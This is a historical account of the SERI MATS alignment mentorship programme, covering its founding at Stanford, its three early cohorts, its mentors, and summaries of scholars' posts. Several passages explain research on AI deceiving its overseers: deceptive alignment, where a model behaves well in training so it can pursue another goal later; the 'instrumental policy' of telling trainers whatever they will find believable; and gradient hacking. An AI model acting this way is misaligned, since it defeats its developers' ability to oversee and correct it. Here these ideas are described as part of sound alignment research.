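# The founding and early cohorts of SERI MATS, an alignment research mentorship programme (2021–2023)

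## Alignment research in 2021 and the Stanford group that started the programme

SERI MATS trained and mentored people who wanted to do research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of faculty and students at Stanford University, started the programme as a trial in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. MATS stood for "ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars". By early 2023 the organisers had run three cohorts. They brought the participants in the second and third, called scholars, to Berkeley, California, to work near established researchers.

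### The problem and its vocabulary

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They choose a measure of success, the training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, its weights, until the system scores well. The objective may not capture what people want. Even if it does, the system can learn a different goal that happened to produce good scores during training. Inner alignment is the task of ensuring that the goals a system acquires in training are the ones its developers trained it towards.

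Ryan Kidd, a scholar in the pilot who now runs MATS, explained the reasoning behind deceptive alignment in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because good behaviour serves a goal other than the training objective, and it may pursue that goal once training is over. Training is a search for weights that do well, and it could produce a system that itself searches, weighing possible outputs against a goal of its own. This inner goal may not match the training objective. If the system can also recognise that it is in training, it best serves its goal, whether that is making paperclips (Kidd's example) or anything else, by producing the outputs its trainers want. Many inner goals would lead to the same good behaviour, so a developer who sees only the behaviour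 cannot tell which of them the system has.

One response is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by working out from its weights and internal activity which steps it carries out to reach an answer. An example from MATS's list of scholars' papers is *A Toy Model of Universality*, in which Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda recovered the algorithm that small networks had learned when trained on an operation from abstract algebra.

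A research agenda sets out which questions a researcher thinks matter most, why, and how to answer them. Alignment researchers have very different agendas. Hubinger's work starts from the worry about an inner optimiser with a single coherent goal. Alex Turner, later a MATS mentor, developed shard theory, which offers another account of how goals might form in training. These differences matter for the programme's history because a newcomer who joined a mentor also took on that mentor's agenda. The organisers came to call the scholars working on one agenda a stream.

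### SERI at Stanford

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist and professor of medicine, wrote to Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate change and of computers in nuclear war, to ask if he would like to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards, whom Stanford had just hired, had never met Luby but agreed at once. By the spring of 2020 the class was in its second year, had about 100 students, and covered nuclear war, climate change, plagues and uncontrollable AI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

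SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and many prioritise existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or permanent collapse of civilisation. Luby and Edwards led SERI from the start, and Stanford AI Safety's *Our People* lists both as its co-directors. SERI is part of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, a long-standing policy research centre.

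Accounts of SERI's founding differ slightly on who deserves the credit. Stanford EA, the university's effective altruism group, credits Kuhan Jeyapragasan and fellow members on its *Meet the Team* page with founding SERI and incubating MATS. Luby told The Stanford Daily that the course came first and drew unexpected interest, and that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", then got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The two accounts are compatible, since the professors had the course and the standing in the university, while the students did much of the organising and MATS came from their side.

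SERI had paired students with mentors well before MATS existed. For its first summer it offered undergraduates stipends of $7,500, with Open Philanthropy funding for 10 to 20 projects. Applicants had to find their own mentor and write a proposal. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, describes the later version as a ten-week summer fellowship, held jointly with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which students worked under mentors on subjects ranging from the nuclear hotline to how fast AI might take off. SERI also ran reading groups, including an introduction to AI safety, and in April 2021 held a conference whose participants included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million over two years for the student work.

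The organisers of MATS adapted the existing model of mentored research projects, narrowing it from the whole range of catastrophic risks to alignment and, at first, to one person's agenda. They also inherited a difficulty that Founders Pledge had raised about SERI as a whole: the effects of such programmes are slow and diffuse, and an undergraduate who takes an interest in existential risk may do nothing of consequence about it for years. SERI has since continued its broader work, and held a symposium on emerging technologies in 2026.

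### What BERI did

Student programmes at large universities can find it slow, and sometimes impossible, to buy food, book travel or hire outside experts through ordinary university channels. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) exists to get round this. It is a public charity, separate from any university, which Andrew Critch founded in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

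BERI offers its services free to university groups working on existential risk. It buys their equipment, software and food, keeps an Uber account for their travel and hires people to help with their research. BERI reported that by May 2022 it had provided more than $4 million of such support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. A year later it described its help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

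Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* records a $400,000 grant to BERI in June 2022 for SERI's summer fellowships. BERI, a charity, could then spend the money on the university group's behalf. MATS also had BERI's help from the beginning. Its first announcement thanked Open Philanthropy for a grant and "Sawyer from BERI" for handling the financial logistics.

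### From a reading course to research

In that announcement, published in December 2021 as the trial was ending, SERI also said it wanted to ease the transition from finishing an alignment reading group to working on the problems as a part-time or full-time job. Interested students could already learn the main arguments about alignment from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run from Cambridge, England, in which participants read set texts and discussed them in groups. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Graduates knew about the open problems from their reading, but they had no supervisor, no research to show an employer and no obvious way of getting either.

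Kidd later said that without a programme, people applied for a grant, moved to a city where researchers worked and hoped that a potential mentor would answer their emails. In his view, training a researcher takes a long time and often requires apprenticeship, because experienced researchers never write down part of what they know. If that is right, more reading material would not have been enough to train new researchers. The attention of the few people able to supervise was scarce, and the founders built the programme around it.

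The course also supplied the first applicants. SERI asked the course's discussion leaders to name promising participants, then interviewed the people they named. This was quick and guaranteed that everyone had done the basic reading, but it also limited the pilot to people who had taken the course and impressed a discussion leader. Kidd, who entered this way, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that all the pilot scholars had been through the first run of the course, whose organisation is now called BlueDot Impact.

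SERI's stated goal was to increase the number of people working on "alignment theory". In a comment under the announcement, an organiser said they had no exact definition to hand, but gave a working definition of research that tries to "reason about alignment from first principles" rather than run experiments. The organiser's examples were *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues' paper setting out the argument about inner optimisers; "inaccessible information", Paul Christiano's term for things an AI system may know but people cannot easily check; and most of the posts on a reading list Hubinger had drawn up.

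One reason to start with theory was that the systems that worried alignment researchers did not yet exist. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, has remarked on how well safety theorists anticipated deceptive behaviour without any systems to study. Theory is also easier to start, since it requires a reading list and someone to argue with rather than computing power and engineering skill. But no experiment can show a piece of pure theory to be wrong, so evaluating it depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. In the pilot, Hubinger evaluated every scholar's written work, although SERI also invited readers to vote and comment. The preference for theory did not last, and theory is now one of seven MATS tracks.

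### The people who ran it

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop founded the programme and organised the pilot. Hubinger was the pilot's only mentor, and he also mentored in both of the larger cohorts that followed. According to a former scholar's profile in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. He later moved to the AI company Anthropic.

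Kidd joined the programme as a scholar after doing a physics PhD at the University of Queensland, where he had also run the local effective altruism group for several years. During the pilot he travelled to Berkeley, met the organisers and gave them a list of recommendations drawn from that experience, and they asked him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to found the Center for AI Safety with the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Warlop helped with one more programme before leaving too. Christian Smith, who had studied physics and teaching at Stanford and organised events and educational programmes, joined shortly after Kidd took over.

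Kidd gave no dates when he told this story to Into AI Safety, but The Org, a staff-directory site, has profiles of both men. Its *Ryan Kidd* profile lists him as co-director from April 2022, and its *Christian Smith* profile lists Smith at the programme from June. The handover therefore probably happened in the spring and summer of 2022, as the organisers were moving from a handful of scholars to a full cohort. Kidd and Smith have led MATS ever since, mostly as co-executive directors; in 2026 Kidd became chief executive, with Smith as chief operating officer. MATS calls them both co-founders, which fairly describes their role in building the organisation, though Zhang and Warlop had started the programme before either of them helped to run it.

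### The three cohorts

The programme grew quickly under its new leaders. MATS describes summer 2022 as its first full-scale programme, and by its own count, the number of scholars nearly doubled the following winter and the number of mentors more than doubled. Kidd says the pilot had five participants, but he is probably counting only those who went on to the two-month research stage, since SERI had expected 10 to 15 posts from the six-week trial, one from each participant.

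| Cohort | Dates and length | Scholars | Mentors | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Winter 2021–22: six-week part-time trial, then two months of research | 5 | 1 | Trial online |
| Summer 2022 | Five weeks, then eight weeks | 31 | 7 | Online, then Berkeley |
| Winter 2022–23 | Six weeks, then two months | 58 | 17 | Online, then Berkeley |

In 2026 MATS is an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. It counts 631 participants since late 2021. Its announcement *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort up to then, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors.

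## The pilot with a single mentor, winter 2021–22

The pilot had two stages. In the first, each participant wrote one post about someone else's research. Hubinger read the posts and decided who would go on to the second stage, which was two months of original research under his supervision.

### How the trial worked

SERI interviewed the people that the AGI Safety Fundamentals discussion leaders had suggested. Those it accepted began a six-week trial in the autumn of 2021, and SERI paid them for 10 hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a distillation, a post that explains an existing piece of research and then extends it. Participants signed up for the pieces that interested them from a selection Hubinger had made, mostly from the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish and criticise informal work.

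Those who passed would spend two months, alone or in teams, on a problem from another of Hubinger's lists, which covered open subproblems in alignment. SERI hoped to keep supporting them afterwards if he judged their research good.

Hubinger therefore chose the reading, the source posts and the research problems, and also graded the results. This made the pilot simple to run and left every judgement about research to an experienced researcher. But a participant whose argument he found unconvincing had no other mentor to persuade. SERI did invite researchers he knew to mentor any participant whose post they liked, but Hubinger remained the only mentor.

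### Why test people with a distillation?

Hubinger already knew the source posts, so he could quickly see from a distillation whether a participant had understood the argument. The extension gave some evidence of independent thought, since the participant had to find an objection, a consequence or a piece of evidence that the original lacked. Original research would have been a more direct test, but beginners can rarely produce any in 60 hours. Hubinger would also have learned little from a failed project, because good researchers' projects fail too.

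The test revealed little about participants' ability to choose a problem, which is a large part of research, because Hubinger had done most of the choosing. Explaining an argument also does not show that someone can prove a theorem, run an experiment or work for months without a source text. Fluent writers had an advantage, and some source posts were harder than others. The distillations open with a statement that the participant wrote under Hubinger's "direct guidance and mentorship", so he was grading work he had helped to shape. He presumably learned something from seeing how each person took advice, but an outside reader cannot tell which ideas were whose.

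SERI published the posts on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site with a wider readership. It planned to release a couple a day between 7 and 17 December 2021 and asked readers to vote and comment. Publishing the posts let Hubinger get further opinions with almost no extra effort and gave participants public work to point to. It also exposed beginners' first attempts to criticism from established researchers.

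The comments were more useful than the votes, which depend heavily on how many people notice a post. On 14 December, the day one of the distillations appeared, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its first technical report. In a listing of that week's posts on LessWrong (2021), ARC's announcement has 228 points and the distillation has 39.

### A distillation in detail: natural abstractions

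That distillation was Callum McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), about an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that drops most of the detail about a thing but still supports good predictions. Let X be the full state of a system and Y something far away that X affects. Noise between the two hides most of the detail in X, and the abstraction, f(X), keeps whatever still affects Y. Because f depends on X alone, the same summary should help predict many other distant things. For example, an astronomer who treats a star as a single point with a mass can predict the path of any planet around it.

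McDougall split Wentworth's hypothesis into three claims: that the physical world allows compact summaries of this kind, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds, including AI systems, will converge on the same ones. If all three are true, researchers should find it easier to understand what an AI system is computing and to direct it towards things people care about.

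In the most hopeful case, which Wentworth calls alignment by default, developers first train a model to make predictions until it contains a simple representation of human values. They then train another system that can use that representation. Wentworth put the chance of this working at 10–20%, even if the first step succeeds. McDougall was also sceptical, because a system that can represent human values can probably also represent what people say about their values. If its training signal comes from human feedback, it will score better by following what people say they value.

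McDougall mainly worked out consequences for other alignment problems and gathered evidence. He argued that the hypothesis has opposing implications for deceptive alignment. If the training objective is a natural abstraction, a system is more likely to adopt that objective as its own goal and less likely to settle on a rough substitute. But a system can only deceive its trainers if it has a good model of what they want, and a natural concept is easier to model.

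Much of the evidence McDougall gathered seems to count against the hypothesis. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow, and if human cultures diverge that far, AI systems might diverge much further. A reader had raised a similar objection in a comment on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that set out his research plan for the idea. Some single neurons in image-recognition networks respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs alike. Such networks also tend to classify pictures by texture, while people would use shape. In favour of the hypothesis, McDougall cited a neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects text with images, which responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and also to the written word "spider".

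McDougall answered much of the unfavourable evidence with a picture from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In it, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts and rely on muddled ones. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer again, and beyond that point the concepts may become alien. McDougall thought the odd neurons and the texture bias belonged to the middle range, where concepts are muddled.

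This reply is reasonable, but if researchers can attribute every mismatch with human concepts to a model's immaturity, no result from a current model could count against the hypothesis. McDougall partly avoided this problem by making a prediction. People see a moving, three-dimensional world, so models trained on video should rely on shape more than models trained on still images do. He also suggested comparing activity in human brains and in networks as they process the same concept.

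Wentworth called the post a "solid piece" but said that McDougall had mostly listed and answered arguments against the hypothesis, giving few positive reasons to believe it. He also said that McDougall had misreported one of his estimates. McDougall wrote that Wentworth thought it about 70% likely that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth's estimate was about the inputs to human values, the things in the world that people care about, and he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was much less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, and he thought McDougall's point about cultural differences was the main kind of argument against that idea.

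The misreading had little effect on McDougall's post, because he had said that most of it would not assume the claim. Wentworth has also conceded elsewhere that his own writing explained the distinction poorly. In his reply, McDougall gave some of the missing positive reasons, including that humans evolved under pressure to find high-level models that help them act, and that other systems under similar pressure might well find the same ones.

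One other reader thought the post had skipped the most important problem, how to decide where one abstraction ends and the next begins, and doubted that the hypothesis made deception more likely. Another noticed that the opening summary called abstractions "high-dimensional" instead of "low-dimensional", which McDougall corrected. As a test of ability, the post showed that he could organise a scattered debate and take positions in it. The comments also provided a check by the person whose ideas McDougall was explaining, which Hubinger's verdict alone could not.

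### Other posts in the sequence

Kidd's *Introduction to inaccessible information* (2021) distilled a post by Christiano about a hypothetical model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Its trainers can check its predictions against her words, but they cannot check a report of her thoughts. If they train it to give such reports anyway, it may learn to give whichever answer they will find most believable, which Christiano called the instrumental policy. He feared that this policy would be easier to learn than honesty, because a capable model can already predict what its trainers will believe, whereas to report honestly it must also learn to translate its internal picture into words.

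Kidd examined why a trainer might prefer a false explanation to a true one. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, based on the fact that he refuses it every third day. A trainer may find it more plausible that Bob refuses it on cold days and today is cold. Kidd then connected Christiano's problem to Hubinger's work. A deceptively aligned system would have a reason to hide its workings, so whether it is deceptive could be inaccessible information. Even an honest system might use concepts that people lack. If an exotic nanobot were making Alice cough, a model that could answer only in familiar terms might report that she was sick.

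He also tested the idea on a new project. MIRI had recently announced plans to collect human-written explanations for the decisions of an AI that runs a text adventure game, and to train a model to explain its choices in the same way. Kidd doubted that the model's explanations would necessarily be true, since it could learn to write what readers find convincing.

One reader objected that naming examples of inaccessible information was a kind of cheating, because nobody can say what is missing if it really does not fit human concepts. The reader thought it would be better to start by designing a system that represents the things people want to know about. Kidd replied that such a system might lose out to competitors that used more alien concepts, though he added that he was "very new to this field". The post shows that Kidd, a physicist, had learned the vocabulary quickly and could apply it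 to a new case, but almost all of the concepts he used came from Christiano and Hubinger.

Cameron Berg, who was studying cognitive science at Yale, wrote *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). It discusses the work of Steven Byrnes, who studies what people building AI might learn from the brain's learning algorithms. Berg reasoned that a full account of how the brain works would have to explain how to build a system at least as aligned with human values as a typical person. He proposed that researchers focus on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and on affective empathy, the tendency to share their feelings.

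Hubinger publicly criticised this. He wrote that any system that predicts people well will need theory of mind, so developers would probably get it without copying the brain. He saw a clearer case for studying how humans come to have empathy, because a system can predict people without it. He also questioned Berg's claim that some human-like preferences require online learning (continuing to learn while in use). Berg's example was a man who dislikes bitter food but wants to keep to a healthy diet. Hubinger saw no reason why a system could not acquire such a preference during training.

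Byrnes, who had strongly endorsed the post, disagreed with Hubinger about online learning. He pointed out that all learning within a person's lifetime is online learning, and that a brain without it would resemble that of someone with severe amnesia. Berg agreed with Byrnes and suggested that the dispute might be about where "training" ends. The exchange gives a rare view of Hubinger assessing a participant's work. It is also a reasonable argument for having more than one judge, because Byrnes, who knew the source material best, sided with Berg on one of Hubinger's two objections.

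Another participant wrote about gradient hacking, in which a system influences its own training so that its goal is preserved. A reader thought the post said too little about how this would happen and asked whether its examples would work in a toy neural network.

Two more posts from the same week probably belong to the sequence. L Rudolf L's *Understanding and controlling auto-induced distributional shift*, published on 13 December, is about systems whose outputs change the data they later receive, as when a recommendation algorithm alters its users' tastes. Marc Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, published the next day, is about whether favouring models that compute their answers quickly would improve safety.

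### The research months

Hubinger accepted between a third and a half of the participants, assuming that the five people Kidd remembered on Into AI Safety were the ones who passed and that SERI received as many posts as it expected. SERI did not publicly explain his choices or say who passed, so outsiders can't check whether the best distillations led to the best research.

The research is also hard to trace, because acknowledgements often name the programme but not the cohort. The most likely product of the pilot is Vivek Hebbar's post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, published on 21 May 2022, before the summer cohort began. Hebbar credits Hubinger's mentorship through SERI MATS.

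Hebbar studied the shape of the set of solutions that training can find. If a network with N weights fits k training examples exactly, a small change to the weights preserves the fit only if the network's output on every example stays the same. To a first approximation, each example therefore rules out movement in one direction, the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the weights. This leaves N − r directions in which the weights can move freely, where r is the number of linearly independent gradients. With 1,000 weights and 10 examples, there are 990 free directions if all the gradients are independent and 995 if only five are. The "basin" around a solution is flatter when there are more free directions.

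Hebbar argued that the gradients usually become dependent because the network has discarded information that distinguishes one training input from another. He thought dependence was more likely when that information is lost in an early layer or at a ReLU, a common component that outputs zero when its input is negative.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained in a comment why this might matter. Some people think training tends to end up in flat basins because they take up more of the space of possible weights. If so, knowing what makes a basin flat could help researchers predict whether training will produce a deceptive system. Shah thought the evidence supported the claim that training favours flat basins, but was inconclusive. Another of Hubinger's scholars later set out the core mathematics more rigorously and explained some reservations about the approach.

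This was a precise claim with a derivation that others could check and rework, which the distillations had not required. By October 2022, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, the call for applications to the third run, listed Hebbar himself as a mentor alongside Hubinger and Wentworth.

Berg's later work is easier to trace than his part in the pilot's second stage. His LessWrong profile gives his affiliation as "SERI MATS '21" and lists *Paradigm-building*, a series of posts on how to approach alignment from first principles, which may have come out of that stage. Years later he was studying prosocial AI at the company AE Studio, a subject close to that of his distillation, so the trial seems to have influenced his research as well as tested him.

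### What SERI changed

SERI said in December 2021 that it wanted more mentors and would probably run the programme again in the spring or summer. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang announced the second run in April 2022. Its mentors included Wentworth and Beth Barnes as well as Hubinger, so a scholar's prospects no longer depended on one researcher's interests and judgement. By the third run, anyone could apply by answering written questions set by the mentor they hoped to work with. The organisers kept the pilot's basic order of preparation followed by the main period of research.

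The organisers were less thorough about recording what they had learned. SERI planned to publish its takeaways a week or two after the last distillation, and offered to describe how the programme was created, for other organisers, if readers were interested. At least one reader replied that they would be very interested, but neither piece seems to have appeared. The fullest insider account of the pilot is still the one Kidd gave on a podcast years later.

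## Choosing mentors and organising their streams

The second run had several mentors, so the organisers had to decide whose research newcomers should learn and how much freedom to give each mentor. Kidd, Warlop and Zhang (2022) explained their reasoning in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the April announcement of the summer cohort.

### The argument for many mentors

The organisers called the field "pre-paradigmatic". Alignment researchers did not agree on which questions mattered most or what would count as an answer, so nobody could say which agenda would succeed. The organisers therefore wanted to support many agendas and "decorrelate failure", so that a mistake that made one agenda fail would not make the others fail too.

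They also believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and that reading alone was worse for many people. A capable scholar might also help the mentor by acting as a research assistant. They generally preferred scholars to spend the first few months on the mentor's agenda rather than their own.

If mentoring matters this much, a programme can only grow as fast as its supply of mentors. Kidd and colleagues called mentor time their limiting constraint, so they planned to filter applicants strictly and would sooner reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. They also planned to make the programme "mentor-centered", adapting its structure to each mentor's wishes and letting mentors leave whenever they liked.

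They were less worried about the supply of scholars. They thought many people had the talent for alignment research but lacked contacts, peers, money or the willingness to take risks, all of which a programme could provide.

The argument is coherent, but it makes the choice of mentors very important. If scholars start on their mentor's agenda, the programme's research will only be as varied as its mentors' agendas, and a poor choice of mentor will affect several scholars at once. The freedom to leave also put most of the risk on the scholars, who might have travelled a long way to work with one person.

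Surveys of later cohorts give some support to the claim about teaching. In *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 61% of scholars said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% named mentorship as the most valuable element, and the rest chose something else or did not choose. Neither figure compares mentored scholars with similar people who had only read. The figures also hide a lot of variation. A scholar from summer 2023 wrote *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* after seeing how much people's experiences of being mentored differed.

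### The mentors of summer 2022

The April announcement named six mentors. Hubinger, then at MIRI, continued to work on deceptive alignment, and John Wentworth, an independent researcher, continued to work on natural abstractions. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded the company Aligned AI to study how an AI system should extend human values and concepts to situations it had not encountered in training. Beth Barnes, at Christiano's ARC, worked on evaluating what AI models can do. Leo Gao came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained language models and released them openly. Alex Gray had worked on language models at OpenAI.

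MATS now counts seven mentors for that summer but does not list them. The seventh was probably William Saunders, a research engineer at OpenAI. *Dane Sherburn*, MATS's profile of a former scholar, names Saunders as Sherburn's mentor in an "Autumn 2022 Cohort", but MATS files the profile under summer 2022. MATS's numbering has no separate autumn cohort, so the label may refer to the months after the Berkeley phase. Saunders worked on training language models to find mistakes in other models' output, and Sherburn's project was about getting models to criticise their own arithmetic reasoning.

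### The winter list

*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) names 17 mentors for the next cohort. Four of them (Armstrong, Barnes, Hubinger and Wentworth) had been on the summer list. The table gives each mentor's main affiliation around the time of the cohort.

| Mentor | Affiliation | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner and Quintin Pope | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (Turner); Oregon State University (Pope) | Shard theory |
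| Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman | Aligned AI | Extending values and concepts to new situations |
| Andrew Critch | Encultured AI | Safe interaction among many people and AI systems |
| Beth Barnes | ARC | Testing models for dangerous abilities |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Benchmarks for safe and ethical behaviour |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI, then Anthropic | Deceptive alignment |
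| Jesse Clifton | Center on Long-Term Risk | Avoiding conflict between AI systems |
| John Wentworth | Independent | Natural abstractions |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Why alignment may break down as systems become more capable |
| Neel Nanda | Independent, later Google DeepMind | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Owain Evans | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Truthfulness in language models |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI | How misaligned goals could arise in deep learning |
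| Vanessa Kosoy | Independent, with support from MIRI | A mathematical theory of learning agents |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Why systems might seek power or learn the wrong goal |
| Vivek Hebbar | MIRI | How training shapes the solutions networks find |

### From theory to language models

The programme still had "theory" in its name, but once Hubinger was no longer the only mentor, the mentors were never all theorists. In summer 2022, Barnes, Gao, Gray and probably Saunders had backgrounds in language models. The winter list added Nanda, Evans and Hendrycks, who mostly ran experiments on trained models, and Kosoy and Soares, who did not. Judging by the mentors alone, the balance between theory and experiment changed little from summer to winter.

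The shift is clearer in what people produced. MATS lists eight papers on its page for the winter cohort. Six are about language models, including work on detecting their lies, measuring how often they flatter users and altering their internal activity to change what they write. A seventh is an experiment on a network that solves mazes. Only one is mainly theoretical, a study of how to reward honest predictions when the prediction can change the outcome. The list is a selection of highlights, and at least one author was in a different cohort, so it is only a rough guide to the cohort's work.

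Turner is an author of three of the eight papers, including the one on mazes. He was known for shard theory, but his scholars were looking inside networks and changing their activity to see what happened. His stream moved towards experiments without a change of mentor. The next round of mentors reinforced this shift. The list for summer 2023 did not include Kosoy, Soares or Armstrong, but it did include Ethan Perez, who runs experiments on language models at Anthropic, and Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher.

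The programme had good reasons to move towards experimental work. Capable language models had become easy to obtain, and an experiment lets a beginner find out that an idea is wrong without having to persuade a mentor. But the organisers had wanted a spread of agendas, and interpretability came to dominate. By early 2024, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* included a plan to shift the programme's research away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

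### Would the agendas fail independently?

Kidd chose the summer 2022 mentors himself. He told Into AI Safety that he had picked people whose writing influenced him during the pilot, or who were around the Lightcone office in early 2022, and gave Gray as an example. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, and at the time it ran an office in Berkeley for people working on alignment, where Kidd spent much of his time. After the summer he thought this was a "very arbitrary way" to influence the future of AI safety. The programme had just hosted about 30 scholars and now had funding for 60, and he worried that the research directions it emphasised early on would have lasting effects in such a young field.

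His method also matters for the argument about failure. Suppose each agenda has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. The probability that all n agendas fail is then 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52% with seven agendas and about 83% with 17.

Now suppose that all the agendas rely on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 40% with seven agendas and 49% with 17. Adding more mentors cannot raise it above 50%.

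Many of the 17 mentors had ties to one another or to the programme. Turner and Pope worked on shard theory together, and Armstrong and Gorman ran the same company, so the mentors had at most 15 separate agendas. Hubinger, Soares, Hebbar and Kosoy all had ties to MIRI, and Hubinger had mentored Hebbar. Critch had founded BERI, which handled the programme's money. Hendrycks had founded the Center for AI Safety with Zhang, who had helped start MATS. Ngo had designed the curriculum of the course from which SERI recruited the pilot's scholars.

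The mentors knew each other but still disagreed. Shard theorists reject much of Hubinger's picture of an inner optimiser. Wentworth wanted to understand abstraction before trying to build anything, while Barnes wanted to test the models that companies were about to release, using tests that work even if Wentworth is wrong about abstraction.

Other agendas are more likely to fail together. If advanced AI systems turn out to think in concepts that people do not share, three mentors' work would suffer. Wentworth would be less likely to find human values inside those systems, and both interpretability and Armstrong's attempt to extend human concepts to new situations would become much harder.

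Choosing mentors whose work one has read or who share one's office also leaves out whole disciplines. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* asked for talks on ethics and its relation to science, and suggested working with the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. The organisers left one route open to outsiders in winter 2022–23, when people could apply with their own research proposal, although Kidd and colleagues warned that this route was likely to be more selective.

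Kidd's choices probably gave the programme a variety of methods within one intellectual community. That was much better than relying on Hubinger alone, but it offered little protection against a mistake the whole community shared.

### How a stream worked

In winter 2022–23 each stream's mentor set its scholars' initial direction, but Kidd and colleagues expected scholars by default to develop their own as the programme went on. In April they had stressed the benefits of working on the mentor's agenda, so by October they were giving more weight to independence.

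Hubinger's streams included examples of both. Johannes Treutlein, a scholar in summer 2022, called MATS a "matchmaker" that got him involved in Hubinger's projects, and he co-authored a paper that Hubinger led. That fits the hope that scholars would be useful to their mentors. In the winter, Jesse Hoogland joined Hubinger's "Deceptive AI" stream, became interested in how AI systems develop during training and later helped launch a separate agenda on that question.

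Some scholars changed mentors. Thomas Larsen worked under Wentworth in the summer and Soares in the winter. Several scholars switched during the programme when their interests diverged, according to *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, the organisers' later reply to criticism that such programmes were expanding the field too fast.

The organisers knew that newcomers might simply adopt their mentor's beliefs. They told scholars to "download but don't defer", that is, to learn how their mentor saw the problem without assuming the mentor was right. Members of a stream usually shared an office room, so the organisers tried to split them up for housing and discussion groups. This gave scholars regular contact with people who had learned a different view.

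A stream could also become a lasting team. Turner and Cloud, who now mentor together, call theirs "Team Shard". They sell team shirts to the public but reserve coloured ones for members. Loyalty to a team probably helps scholars through a hard project, but it may also make it a little harder for them to conclude that the team's theory is wrong.

### How much time did a mentor give?

Mentors had an average of about 4.4 scholars each in summer 2022 (31 scholars for 7 mentors) and about 3.4 in winter 2022–23 (58 for 17). The average fell because the organisers recruited mentors faster than they recruited scholars.

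Kidd and colleagues told winter applicants that mentors would meet scholars for around one to two hours a week during the Berkeley phase, with more frequent contact on Slack. If each scholar met the mentor separately, the average mentor spent about 3.5 to 7 hours a week in meetings. At the summer's ratio of scholars to mentors, it would have been about 4.5 to 9 hours. Meeting the whole stream at once would have taken far less time, but scholars would have had less of the individual attention that the organisers thought so important.

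Meeting a mentor for one to two hours a week came to 8 to 16 hours over eight weeks, or 2.5% to 5% of the time of a scholar working 40 hours a week. In their reply on movement building, the organisers acknowledged that scholars had "far more contact with their peers than mentors", but saw an advantage in this because peers from other streams would question each other's assumptions.

Leon Lang, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam who was a scholar that winter, has compared this with a PhD. He wrote that MATS mentoring is also often weekly but lasts for a limited time, while a doctoral student has a supervisor for several years. He thought those years were probably often necessary for developing good research taste, roughly the ability to tell which problems are worth working on.

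A student who sees a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 180 hours of supervision over four years, more than ten times what a winter scholar could expect from the Berkeley phase. A four-month extension at the same rate would bring the scholar's total to between 25 and 50 hours. That is enough for a mentor to steer a project away from obvious mistakes and judge whether someone has promise, but very little for training a researcher who can set an original agenda. Producing such researchers was one of the organisers' aims, and they relied on extensions and later jobs for much of the training.

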